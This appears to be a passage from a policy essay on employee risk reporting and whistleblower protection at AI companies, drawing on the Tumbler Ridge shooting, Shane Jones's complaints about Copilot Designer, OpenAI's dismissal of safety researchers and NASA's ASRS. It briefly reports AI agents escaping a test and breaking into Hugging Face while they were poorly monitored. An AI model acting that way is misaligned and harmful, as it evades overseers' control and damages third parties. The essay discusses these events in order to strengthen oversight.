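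OpenAI's rule at the time required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. The company told the Journal that it also weighs users' privacy and the distress that an unnecessary police visit can cause. It banned the account, but the user opened another, which OpenAI didn't discover until after the shooting.

On 10 February 2026, the same person killed two family members at home and then five students and a teacher at a school in Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI contacted the police after learning of the shooting. Later that month, its vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had already loosened its criteria for referring accounts to the police. A user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack, and mental health and behavioural experts helped to assess difficult cases. She wrote that OpenAI would have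 referred the account under the new rules. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in a letter that Fortune (2026) reported in April.

The parties still dispute who made the original decision. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes 30 complaints filed on 2 September by people present at the shooting. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators recommended calling the police and that the global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied that the head of global affairs had any part in the decision or that public relations influenced it. He said that the investigators and the legal department report to him.

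No court has settled this. British Columbia's government has also sued, arguing that one phone call could have prevented the shooting (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). In November, OpenAI asked a judge to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits and keep the chat records sealed (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). Without seeing the chats, outsiders can't judge how alarming they were in June 2025.

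No one can be sure, also, that a call to the police would have prevented the shooting. Local police already knew the shooter, had visited the home several times over mental health concerns, and had once temporarily removed guns from it. A report from OpenAI might have led them to act differently, or it might have changed nothing.

By the Journal's account, this report got further than most. Employees noticed the danger, argued about it and reached the company's leaders. More levels of escalation would have helped only if the people at the next level had been willing to question the threshold. When several reviewers believe a rule gives the wrong answer in a case where people might die, a company could require someone who didn't write the rule to question it and decide the case within hours.

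Such a review would also have drawbacks. Suppose 2,000 accounts a year look equally worrying and two of their users go on to attack someone. Reporting all of them would send the police after 1,998 people who weren't going to hurt anyone. Knowing the real numbers would make it much easier to say where the threshold should be, but OpenAI hasn't published them.

### Shane Jones and the closed ticket

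Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, had trouble getting his report to the right people. He didn't work on the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, but tested it in his own time. The tool used OpenAI's DALL-E 3 model, so Microsoft and OpenAI could each regard the problem as partly the other's.

GeekWire and Jones's own letters give the following sequence:

- **1 December 2023:** Jones told his leadership team that he had found a way around some of DALL-E 3's safeguards. They sent him to Microsoft's security incident system. The same day, its staff replied that the problem didn't seem to affect Microsoft's network or accounts, suggested that he try OpenAI's website, and closed the case.
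- **9 December:** He reported it to OpenAI through the website and, he says, heard nothing.
- **14 December:** He posted an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI's board to suspend DALL-E 3. His manager told him that Microsoft's legal department wanted it deleted immediately. He deleted it, and says he never received the promised explanation.
- **30 January 2024:** He wrote to members of Congress and Washington state's attorney general. He later met Senate staff.
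- **14 February:** He posted his concerns on an internal channel for senior leaders, where they received more than 70,000 views.
- **6 March:** He wrote to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, and to a committee of Microsoft's board.

In the letter to the board committee, *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns*, Jones (2024) also described the channel run by Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, an email address that forwarded messages to five people. He received no tracking number and knew of no deadline for a reply. When he met a senior leader for Copilot Designer, he learned that the office didn't forward reports about the product to its team. This is only Jones's account, but a company could check it in an afternoon by sending in a test report.

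Microsoft and OpenAI both said they had investigated and found that Jones's technique did not bypass their safety filters. Microsoft added that a senior product leader had passed Jones's feedback to OpenAI. Microsoft also told O'Brien (2024, *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*) that it had recommended its "robust internal reporting channels". Jones replied that he had used them.

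The companies' denials address only part of his complaint. By March, Jones was mainly worried about harmful images that appeared without any trick. For example, he said that the prompt "car accident" could produce a sexualised picture of a woman. He sent the board committee a link to more than 200 images. OpenAI itself had disclosed that an early version of DALL-E 3 sometimes produced suggestive images from harmless prompts. A triage team that treated his complaint only as a claim about a security flaw could disprove that claim and miss the larger problem of harmful images from ordinary prompts.

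Within two days of the March letters, Microsoft had blocked several of the prompts Jones had complained about, and the tool refused to draw teenagers with assault rifles. It could still produce violent car crash scenes and images of Disney characters, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024). The timing suggests that publicity led to changes that three months of internal reports had not, though Microsoft said it adjusted its filters continually.

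Microsoft never withdrew the product. Jones kept his job, and OpenAI later thanked him for finding another problem, according to AIWI's case study *Shane Jones*. AIWI found no public information on whether Microsoft's board or the FTC acted on his requests. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* describes an incident response programme for AI. To fix the problems that Jones described, the programme would also have to give employees a tracking number and send their reports to the team that runs the product.

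### Acting together

Jones acted alone for most of this time. Employees who share a concern can also raise it together, which spreads the personal risk and makes it harder for managers to dismiss them as fussy. The largest recent example is "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on 28 July 2026. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed it, including 394 at OpenAI, according to Korbak and colleagues.

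The signatories want the US government to help countries work together on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Engadget's *AI company employees petition US government for regulation*). They went to the government because a company that slows down alone may fall behind, a problem that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes.

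Fortune (2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the letter's signatories. OpenAI agreed that the world may at some point need to pace AI progress, in a statement quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Support from leaders probably made signing safer, so the 394 signatures are weaker evidence of how many OpenAI employees would openly oppose their leaders.

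The petition hasn't settled the matter. The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* reports that President Trump has called demands for a slowdown a "hoax". It also cites an Axios investigation, based on more than 20 interviews, which found in November that researchers and executives at OpenAI and Anthropic were still divided over how fast to go.

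Petitions suit broad questions like this one, because a text that 1,200 people can sign has to be fairly general. People wouldn't organise one about a narrow problem like folder permissions. Joint reports can work on a smaller scale, though. If six engineers from three teams report the same hazard together, a company could treat that as a trigger to send the report straight to the risk team.

### How many people should be able to stop work

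An employee with the power to halt a launch can use it in a minute, whereas a petition takes weeks to organise. The argument for giving many people this power is that nobody knows in advance who will notice a problem. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees and three of them have noticed a serious hazard. If 20 employees chosen at random can stop a launch, there is about a 6 per cent chance that they include any of those three. Choosing testers and evaluators instead would improve the odds, but would still leave out a support worker who noticed the hazard by reading complaints.

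The main argument against letting any employee stop a launch is the number of false alarms. Suppose each employee, deciding independently, has a one in 1,000 chance of wrongly stopping any given launch. The chance of at least one false stop is 2 per cent if 20 people can stop the launch and 63 per cent if 1,000 can. Requiring two people to agree that there is a problem would reduce the 63 per cent to about 26 per cent, but someone who was the only witness to a problem could no longer stop the launch.

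How long a stop lasts may matter more than how many people can order one. The 1,000 employees in this example would cause an average of one false stop per launch. If each stop lasts four hours, the average delay is at most four hours, which most companies could accept. If each lasts until a committee meets the following week, managers will soon find ways to discourage people from ordering them.

Delay can also be dangerous. If an employee had stopped OpenAI from restoring the old version of GPT-4o, the sycophantic model would have stayed online. A sensible rule would exempt security fixes and returns to an earlier version, unless the fix looks dangerous.

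People could also misuse the power, for example to hold up a rival team's product or to win an unrelated argument. Recording who made each stop and why would discourage this, though it would also discourage some honest stops. The company should punish only clear bad faith, because if it punishes people for being wrong, they will wait until they are certain.

Stop authority also doesn't help when the danger comes from failing to act. The employees worried about the Tumbler Ridge account wanted OpenAI to call the police, and the company had already banned the account. GPT-4o is the better case for stop authority, because a short delay would have given the testers time to work out what was bothering them, though someone would still have had to trust their judgment over the metrics.

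Leaders can stop work themselves. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier-model development after its agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). But giving employees the authority to stop work is most valuable before an incident, when the evidence is usually weaker and leaders have less reason to act.

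A company could therefore let almost anyone order a brief stop, and reserve longer and more expensive ones for fewer people:

| What stops | Who can stop it alone | For how long | Who can restart it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent's task | Anyone using the agent | Until someone has checked the log | The same person, with a note of the reason |
| An agent tool that many teams use | Any employee | 4 hours | The risk owner and someone from the risk team |
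| A model launch | Any employee | 4 hours | An executive outside the product team |
| A model launch, for longer | Any designated tester or evaluator | 2 working days | The same executive, with written reasons |
| A large training run | The chief risk officer | Until the board committee has reviewed it | The board committee |

The last column is as important as the second, because a stop achieves little if the person under pressure to finish can cancel it. Under the second row, the engineer could halt the agents for four hours on day 31. The head of agent tools could restart them early only by convincing someone from the risk team that the agents still needed access to every folder.

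## How reporters are protected from retaliation

The head of agent tools may by now be tired of the engineer, whose report created a month of extra work and who stopped every team's agents for four hours on day 31. Dismissing her for that would be blatant retaliation, and a resentful manager could more easily leave her out of meetings, give her dull projects, or call her "difficult" when promotions come up.

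A company that requires people to report hazards has to protect them from retaliation. In the United States it can't rely on the law to do this, because an employee can follow her company's reporting policy exactly and still not be covered by any whistleblower statute.

### Confidentiality and anonymity

A confidential report includes the reporter's name, but only a few people may see the name. This lets an investigator ask the reporter questions and check later whether her manager has treated her badly. She still depends on everyone who knows her name to keep it secret. If six people know it and each has a 5 per cent chance of accidentally revealing it, there is a 26 per cent chance that at least one of them will. With two people, the chance is about 10 per cent.

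An anonymous report doesn't require her to trust anyone, but a small team can easily defeat it. Each useful detail shrinks the group of people who could have written the report, as in this invented example:

| What the report reveals | Possible authors |
|---|---|
| An agent opened another team's files | 1,000 |
| The author uses this agent | 40 |
| The agent was working on the billing code | 6 |
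| It was repairing a test on Tuesday at 10:40 | 1 |

A good report form asks for all of these details because the company needs them to fix the problem. The manager may be able to guess who reported it without the last one. Suppose one of the six complained about the agent in a team meeting, and the manager thinks she is ten times as likely as each of the others to have reported it. The manager will then be two-thirds sure that she did. If the guess is wrong, the manager may retaliate against someone who never reported anything.

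Someone outside the team can partly protect the reporter's identity by holding the full report and passing on only what the risk owner needs. For example, the head of agent tools can narrow the permissions without knowing which task exposed the problem. The risk team could also search the logs for similar cases and send several at once, so that the reporter's case doesn't stand out. Both steps take time, and there may not be enough if harm could happen today. Reports about a manager's behaviour are the hardest to disguise, since often only one or two other people were present.

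Company software can also identify reporters. A form that requires a company login isn't really anonymous. A former insider at an AI company told AIWI's *AI Companies* campaign that managers would automatically learn if someone had taken part in training on internal whistleblowing. Such notifications draw attention to people before they have reported anything, and the simplest solution is to train everybody.

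### Proving retaliation

Almost every policy on raising concerns forbids retaliation. An employee can invoke the ban, but she still has to show that the company acted against her because of her report. This is hard because managers rarely write down that they are punishing someone for a report, and most employees have done something in the past year that the company could cite instead.

Some laws make retaliation easier to prove by shifting the burden of proof. Under California's SB 53, an employee has to show only that her report probably contributed to the company's decision against her. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have made the same decision for legitimate reasons even without the report. This helps most in cases of dismissal or demotion, because an employee who is no longer invited to meetings may find it hard to show that the company made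 any decision.

Quiet retaliation is easier to detect across many reporters than in one case. AIWI suggests that companies publish the share of reporters who later left. Suppose 40 people file reports in a year and 10 per cent of all staff normally leave. About four of the 40 would be expected to leave, and chance alone would produce eight or more departures only about 4 per cent of the time. If eight left, the board would have good reason to look into all eight departures, although the number wouldn't prove retaliation, because people who report problems may have been unhappier to begin with. The company could compare pay rises and performance ratings in the same way, though it would have to leave out anonymous reporters.

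None of the six AI companies that AIWI rated published outcomes of this kind. A 2024 study that AIWI cites found that 54 per cent of 70 Dutch companies published at least some statistics on whistleblowing cases.

### Who investigates

An investigator who answers to the manager accused of retaliation is of little use. An investigator in the legal department is better, but that department represents the company, which may care more about avoiding a lawsuit than finding out what happened.

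Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, describes how an inquiry can shift its focus to the person who complained. In Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, he recalls a lawyer asking about his views on AI progress and whether he and his team were loyal to the company. This is only his account, and the dispute also involved a document he had shared. But other employees would learn from questions about loyalty that raising a concern can put them under investigation.

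The company should therefore keep its inquiry into the hazard separate from any inquiry into the reporter's conduct, and different people should run them. No one the report criticises should decide on discipline. That decision should wait until the hazard inquiry has established whether the hazard was real, unless the reporter is doing serious harm in the meantime.

### Just culture

Sometimes the hazard is the reporter's own mistake. An engineer who gave an AI agent access to every folder, for example, would need to know what happens to people who admit mistakes like this. Just culture, an approach developed in aviation and medicine, separates honest error from recklessness and usually treats risky shortcuts as a category in between.

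| Conduct | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | She ticks the wrong box and gives the agent access to every folder | Redesign the form; no punishment |
| Risky shortcut | She skips the permissions check because it takes an hour and her whole team skips it | Make the check quicker; explain the danger |
| Recklessness | She turns off the agent's logging to meet a deadline, knowing that it handles customer passwords | Discipline |

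The response depends on what the employee did and knew, not on how much harm followed. A wrong tick that leaks a million passwords calls for the same treatment as one that leaks none. Managers find this difficult after a serious incident because the danger looks obvious in hindsight.

The psychologist James Reason, who did much to develop the idea, recommended asking whether a competent colleague with the same training and information would have done the same as the employee who made the error (the substitution test). If so, punishing her won't prevent the next error and will mainly teach her colleagues to hide theirs.

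Shortcuts that have become normal cause most of the arguments, because a manager who allowed one may later judge the person caught using it. A promise never to punish anyone who reports would go too far, because people could then escape punishment for recklessness by confessing first. Aviation regulators have handled this by granting reporters limited immunity under set conditions.

### What the law protects

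The US has no single whistleblower law for employees, and the main laws relevant to AI companies differ in whom they protect and what kinds of reports they cover.

| Law | Who can use it | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Employees | Violations of law | The government, or people inside the company who can deal with it |
| California's SB 53 | Staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic danger, or violations of SB 53 | The state attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company who can deal with it |
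| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Current and former employees, contractors | Violations of law, or substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor or public body |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, contractors, former staff, applicants and people who help them | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | The company, an authority and sometimes the public |

SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to run an internal channel that covered employees can use anonymously. The company must send the reporter a monthly update on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those accused in a report. Most company policies described so far contain nothing as specific as the monthly update.

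SB 53's protections cover only some employees. An evaluator who tests models for dangerous abilities is covered. An engineer whose job is to write billing software with an agent's help probably isn't, and neither is a support worker who notices five similar complaints. A company could require 1,000 people to report risks while SB 53 protects perhaps 50 of them.

Even for those 50, the threshold is high. A catastrophic risk under SB 53 means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The stray file reads fall far below that. The engineer might have some protection under section 1102.5 if she reasonably believed that exposing customer passwords broke a privacy law, but she has no reason to think of it as a legal violation.

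New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, imposes safety duties on frontier developers but largely leaves the protection of their staff to the state's general labour law. That law is fairly broad, having covered dangers as well as violations since long before RAISE, and contractors since 2022. But it probably wouldn't help someone reporting a permissions problem, which endangers data more than public health or safety.

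European employees have stronger protection. The EU Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. National laws implementing it require organisations with at least 50 workers to have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Employees may report directly to an authority, and they may go public if nobody acts in time or the public is in imminent danger. An employer that punishes a reporter must prove that it had another justification. The report must concern a breach of EU law, but the Directive also counts conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule as a breach.

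Congress may eventually fill some of the US gaps. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. A broader bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also has whistleblower provisions. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, consider Grassley's bill the strongest. It would protect reports inside and outside the company and stop employers from forcing whistleblowers' disputes into private arbitration. As of the paper's August review, all three measures were still proposals. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse.

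### Dangers that break no law

Lawmakers wrote most whistleblower laws to expose fraud, pollution and other violations of existing rules. Few such rules cover frontier AI, so a company can train a model that is good at hacking and test it in a poorly monitored environment without doing anything illegal.

The break-in at Hugging Face shows how this could affect an employee. According to a letter that 20 House Democrats sent to OpenAI in October, two employees had warned executives months earlier that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives' answer was that slowing the testing down would delay the release. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the lawmakers were relying on The New York Times.

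Sayidali and colleagues think it is unclear whether the law would have protected employees like those two if they had then gone to the government. Weak monitoring was not obviously illegal. Under SB 53, the employees would have needed reasonable cause to believe that the danger was catastrophic, and they might have expected a smaller harm, such as an agent breaking into another company.

Grassley's bill would instead protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) cites a federal law that already uses nearly the same test for government employees, an Illinois law that uses it for other employees, and a railway safety law that protects good-faith reports of hazardous conditions. In each case, the employee must honestly or reasonably believe what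 she reports, but doesn't have to prove it.

A draft report from a California working group seemed to suggest protecting reports of a lawful danger only if the danger violated company policy. Bullock and Arnold objected that companies would then have a reason to adopt weaker policies. SB 53 has some of this problem because it lets covered staff report a breach of the company's published framework as a violation of the law, so employees can safely report less if the company promises less in its framework.

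The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. This concern is reasonable for reports to journalists, but much less so for reports to a government office set up to receive them. Bullock and Arnold recommend a secure government hotline partly for this reason. The hotline would also give officials a procedure for acting on reports, which could otherwise sit unread in an ordinary inbox even if they were legally protected.

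A standard that protects reports of "substantial and specific" danger leaves room for argument, so a company may face claims from people whose fears were reasonable but mistaken. Protecting only people who can name a violated statute would be a strange way to avoid those claims, because a new kind of model may pose dangers that no statute covers.

### What company policies promise

Because the law excludes so many people, most of the engineer's protection has to come from her company. The most detailed comparison of company policies is the whistleblowing indicator from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. In late 2025 the institute asked developers what their policies contained. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI answered, and the Chinese developer Z.ai declined.

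| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers safety concerns that break no rule | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, only violations of law |
| Covers misleading claims about AI capabilities | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anonymous reports | Technical safeguards, plus confidentiality for people who give their names | The same | Technical safeguards | Allowed, no safeguards specified |
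| Protects reports outside the company | Broadly | Broadly | Broadly | Only to a competent regulator |
| Spells out what happens after retaliation | Penalties for those responsible | Penalties and an investigation procedure | Penalties and an investigation procedure | Nothing specific |

The first row matters most for employee risk reports. At three of the four companies, the engineer's report would at least fall within the policy's scope, if a permissions problem counts as a credible safety concern. At xAI, she would again have needed to find a law that had been broken.

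All four companies told the institute that their whistleblowing staff could investigate senior management and hire outside experts without approval. That is the best answer the questionnaire allowed, but it would be more convincing if any of them had said how often their staff had done either. Punishing a manager who retaliates may deter others, but it doesn't give the employee their job back, and none of the companies reported a specific remedy for employees who had suffered retaliation, such as reinstatement or compensation.

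OpenAI's policy set no deadlines for acknowledging, updating or resolving a report, while another respondent promised an outcome within 90 days and allowed reporters to go to regulators if it missed that deadline. OpenAI also ticked the broadest option on outside disclosures, which included journalists and civil society groups, but mentioned only government agencies that enforce laws in its explanatory note. An employee who relied on the ticked box could have wrongly expected protection for speaking to a journalist.

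In the survey, whose answers are now a year old, Anthropic's policy looked slightly stronger than OpenAI's, with wider coverage and a procedure for investigating retaliation. OpenAI expanded its policy in January 2026, after what The Information calls similar steps by Anthropic, and its policy may now be the stronger one.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Nine months after OpenAI expanded its policy, it dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI had invited to examine the incident. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

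In its first statement, on 1 October, OpenAI said the three researchers it dismissed had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The statement also described a pattern of misconduct, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). Eight days later, OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI has not published its evidence.

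The researchers each describe a different reason:

- **Korbak** says that OpenAI told him, orally and not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job (Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports both remarks).
- **Balesni** was working on an agreement between companies to keep AI reasoning open to monitoring. He says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", a remark quoted by Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*.
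- **Wang** says the reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. When she clicked on a sensitive message by accident, she says, she told the executive within minutes.

In their joint letter, Korbak and colleagues argue that they followed OpenAI's norms at the time. OpenAI was still writing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation while the work was going on. Balesni says he checked with his managers, removed sensitive details before sharing anything, and understood that senior staff supported his work. The group worries that those norms have since changed without warning, and that former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

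Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed all three researchers and gave their handling of information as the reason, and that at least two of them dealt with outside safety organisations as part of their work. They disagree about whether those contacts went beyond what OpenAI had authorised and whether anyone passed on confidential material, which the researchers deny doing.

According to press reports, OpenAI checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Greenblatt was also working for METR on the Hugging Face investigation at OpenAI's offices, so Korbak, at least, had a legitimate reason to talk to him. But a private app was a poor place to do it. Because the messages are gone, neither OpenAI nor the researchers can show what the researchers did or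 didn't send.

Under the principles of just culture, discipline could be fair if a clear rule existed and the three knowingly broke it, even though they worked on safety. If other competent staff in their positions were doing the same with their managers' knowledge, OpenAI was punishing a shortcut that it had allowed to become normal. Wang's account, if accurate and complete, describes an honest error that she reported immediately. Dismissing someone for that would teach other staff not to report their own mistakes. OpenAI's mention of a pattern suggests that it thinks there was more to these cases, but outsiders can't check that.

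The law probably doesn't protect the three researchers much. SB 53 defines covered employees narrowly. The definition may well include all three, since they worked on safety, but the law doesn't cover disclosures to private evaluators. In Nolan (2026), *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI explains that California protects disclosures to the government or within the company. He thinks disclosures to outside safety groups probably shouldn't have legal protection, but notes that this doesn't settle whether OpenAI was right to dismiss the researchers.

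The 20 House Democrats asked OpenAI to say by 13 November what the three had shared, with whom, and whether it had dismissed anyone else who had raised safety concerns or talked to safety groups. Clear answers would reassure current staff more than another statement about trust, although privacy and employment law may limit what OpenAI can say about individuals.

### The safety executive who lost her job in January

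OpenAI had faced a similar dispute in January 2026, when it dismissed a senior safety executive. She had objected to a planned product launch and raised concerns about child safety a few weeks earlier. OpenAI says that her departure was unrelated to those objections and that she had discriminated against a male employee on the basis of sex. She denies the discrimination allegation.

No one disputes the dismissal or the earlier objections, only the reason for the dismissal. Sayidali and colleagues use the case to argue that almost nobody can prove such a dismissal was retaliation. Their article is a poor basis for deciding which side is right, because they campaign for stronger protections and don't give the evidence behind OpenAI's accusation.

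The timing is weaker evidence of retaliation than it seems, because raising objections is a large part of a safety executive's job. If she objected to something every month, any dismissal would come within weeks of an objection, even if the two were unrelated. For the same reason, a company that did want to punish her could plausibly call the timing a coincidence. An independent investigator would have to look at when the discrimination complaint arrived, who knew about it, and how OpenAI had treated executives who faced similar complaints but hadn't opposed a launch.

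### Working with outside evaluators

OpenAI has good reasons to guard its information. A competitor could save months of work by learning how a new model is built, and a hostile government could do more harm if it had the model itself. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) also mentions a recent scare at the company, the arrest of an OpenAI engineer over the alleged bugging of an executive meeting room.

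Outside evaluators can't do much with official documents alone. They need to ask the people who ran the tests what went wrong, and those people need to be able to answer frankly without worrying about losing their jobs. In September, Sam Altman called giving evaluators "employee-like access" a great idea. Later that month, leading AI companies promised in a White House accord to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Koch, who wrote the article with two other supporters of whistleblowers, notes that OpenAI dismissed the researchers two days later. More employees will soon have jobs like Korbak's, and all of them will know what happened to him.

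The METR investigation suggests that security and openness can coexist to some extent. Two METR employees and Greenblatt worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions. Sensitive material could stay on the premises, and readers could see where something important was missing. Critics thought OpenAI had given METR too little time and access. That is a fair complaint about the six days, but not about the method of working on site and noting important redactions.

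Employees in these roles need the same clarity. Before the work starts, the company could put in writing which evaluators they may talk to, what they may share freely, and what evaluators may see only on company premises. It could also provide a messaging system that keeps a record and name someone to answer questions about borderline cases the same day. The company should not discipline anyone who asks first and follows the answer, even if it later decides the answer was wrong.

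The record would protect both sides in a dispute, but employees will speak less freely if their managers can read it. Anyone who wants to open it should therefore have to give a written reason and get approval from an investigator outside the employee's chain of command.

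## What companies learn from reports and whether harm falls

Suppose the head of agent tools finally limits every agent to the folders its task needs, which solves the problem the engineer reported. The company could learn more from her report by asking why the agents had such wide access and whether its other tools have the same fault.

It is hard to say how much harm this kind of learning prevents. Aviation has the most admired reporting systems but no way to count the accidents they have prevented. Researchers have studied hospital reporting systems much more closely, and the results have mostly been disappointing.

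### From one report to a lasting change

A company usually has to read reports together to find a pattern. Sorting the six reports of stray file reads by agent may point to one faulty tool, while sorting them by date may show that they all followed an update to the model. Trying several groupings is useful because each suggests a different cause.

Investigators trace the cause by asking why until they reach something the company can change. The agent could open the password folder because it had the same permissions as the engineer. It had those permissions because the setup program copies them by default. The security team had approved that default when the tool could only suggest code, and nobody repeated the review when the tool began to run commands.

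The organisational theorists Chris Argyris and Donald Schön would call narrowing the permissions single-loop learning, because it corrects an error without changing the company's rules or goals. In double-loop learning, the company would also change its rules and goals, for example by requiring a new security review whenever a tool gains an ability and accepting slower launches as a result.

The company then has to check whether the fix worked. Suppose staff file one report of stray reads a month on average, and the first month after the fix brings none. If reports arrive independently, that would happen 37 per cent of the time even if the fix had done nothing. Three months without a report would bring the chance down to 5 per cent. Staff may also stop reporting because they have heard about the fix. Logs are much better evidence. If agents used to make 50 stray reads a week, a single week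 without any would be convincing.

Finally, the company tells the reporter, and anyone else who might face the same hazard, what it found and changed. Hospitals rarely do this, according to *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop* (Seferian, Berdahl and colleagues, 2025). The paper also cites research in which only 32 to 65 per cent of hospital reports contained useful information about the working conditions behind an event.

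Their SAFE Loop is a routine for fixing both problems. Each nursing unit chooses one type of medication error to focus on. Nurses learn to write more informative reports, with an emphasis on near misses, and report that type of error for three months. Investigators interview each nurse for 10 to 15 minutes and work out a plan with the unit's leaders. The nurses then hear what caused the errors and what will change.

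Pilot tests of the SAFE Loop at a 915-bed hospital in Los Angeles showed that it was practical and that nurses liked it. The researchers have since randomly assigned 20 nursing units to the SAFE Loop or to usual care, but don't seem to have published the results yet. An AI company could copy this by asking a few teams to look for stray file access for one quarter, as long as they could still report everything else.

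### NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks before, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) traces the Aviation Safety Reporting System, or ASRS, to these events.

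The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, pays for the system but doesn't run it. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA recognised that its power to punish people would make them less willing to trust the system. It therefore asked NASA, which has no such power over pilots, to collect the reports, and NASA has done so since April 1976.

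Anyone can file a report, and most come from people who work in aviation. Each form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details. NASA staff can use it to contact the reporter with questions, then stamp it and return it as a receipt without keeping a copy. They also remove other identifying details from the report. However, NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names included. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) states that NASA has never breached the system's confidentiality.

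The receipt can also protect a pilot who has broken a rule. If the FAA learns about the violation in some other way, it may still record it, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if all of these conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident, and did not reveal a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
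- The pilot can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they should have known about it.

These conditions put just culture into practice. They give pilots a strong reason to report honest mistakes quickly, but no benefit for confessing to deliberate violations. An AI company could offer similar terms to an engineer who accidentally gives an agent too much access.

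NASA now usually receives more than 10,000 reports a month. In February 2026 it received 8,846, including 4,695 from airline and air taxi pilots, 1,302 from flight attendants and 260 from mechanics. It sent 36 alerts that month to organisations that could fix a hazard, about one for every 246 reports. At that rate, an AI company with 1,000 reports a month would issue about four alerts. The other reports can still be useful, because NASA uses them for research, a newsletter and a public database.

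By NASA's account, ASRS helped bring about several major changes:

- crew resource management, which trains crews to communicate better and share decisions
- the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential activity during critical parts of a flight
- the collision warning system now found in airliners
- a new name for the "pilot not flying", who became the "pilot monitoring" to make clear that the job matters

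NASA listed these achievements while celebrating the system's anniversary, and other organisations contributed to them. NASA also acknowledges that the number of accidents prevented is "unknowable". Flying has become much safer since 1976, but aircraft, training and warning equipment have also improved, and there was no comparison group of airlines without ASRS. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* explains that the database can't provide accident rates because reporting is voluntary and NASA does not verify the reports.

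### What US airlines must provide

US airlines must also run their own reporting systems. A rule the FAA adopted in 2015 requires them to have a safety management system, with formal methods for finding and controlling hazards. The requirements remain in force in 2026 as Part 5 of the federal aviation regulations (eCFR, *Safety Management Systems*).

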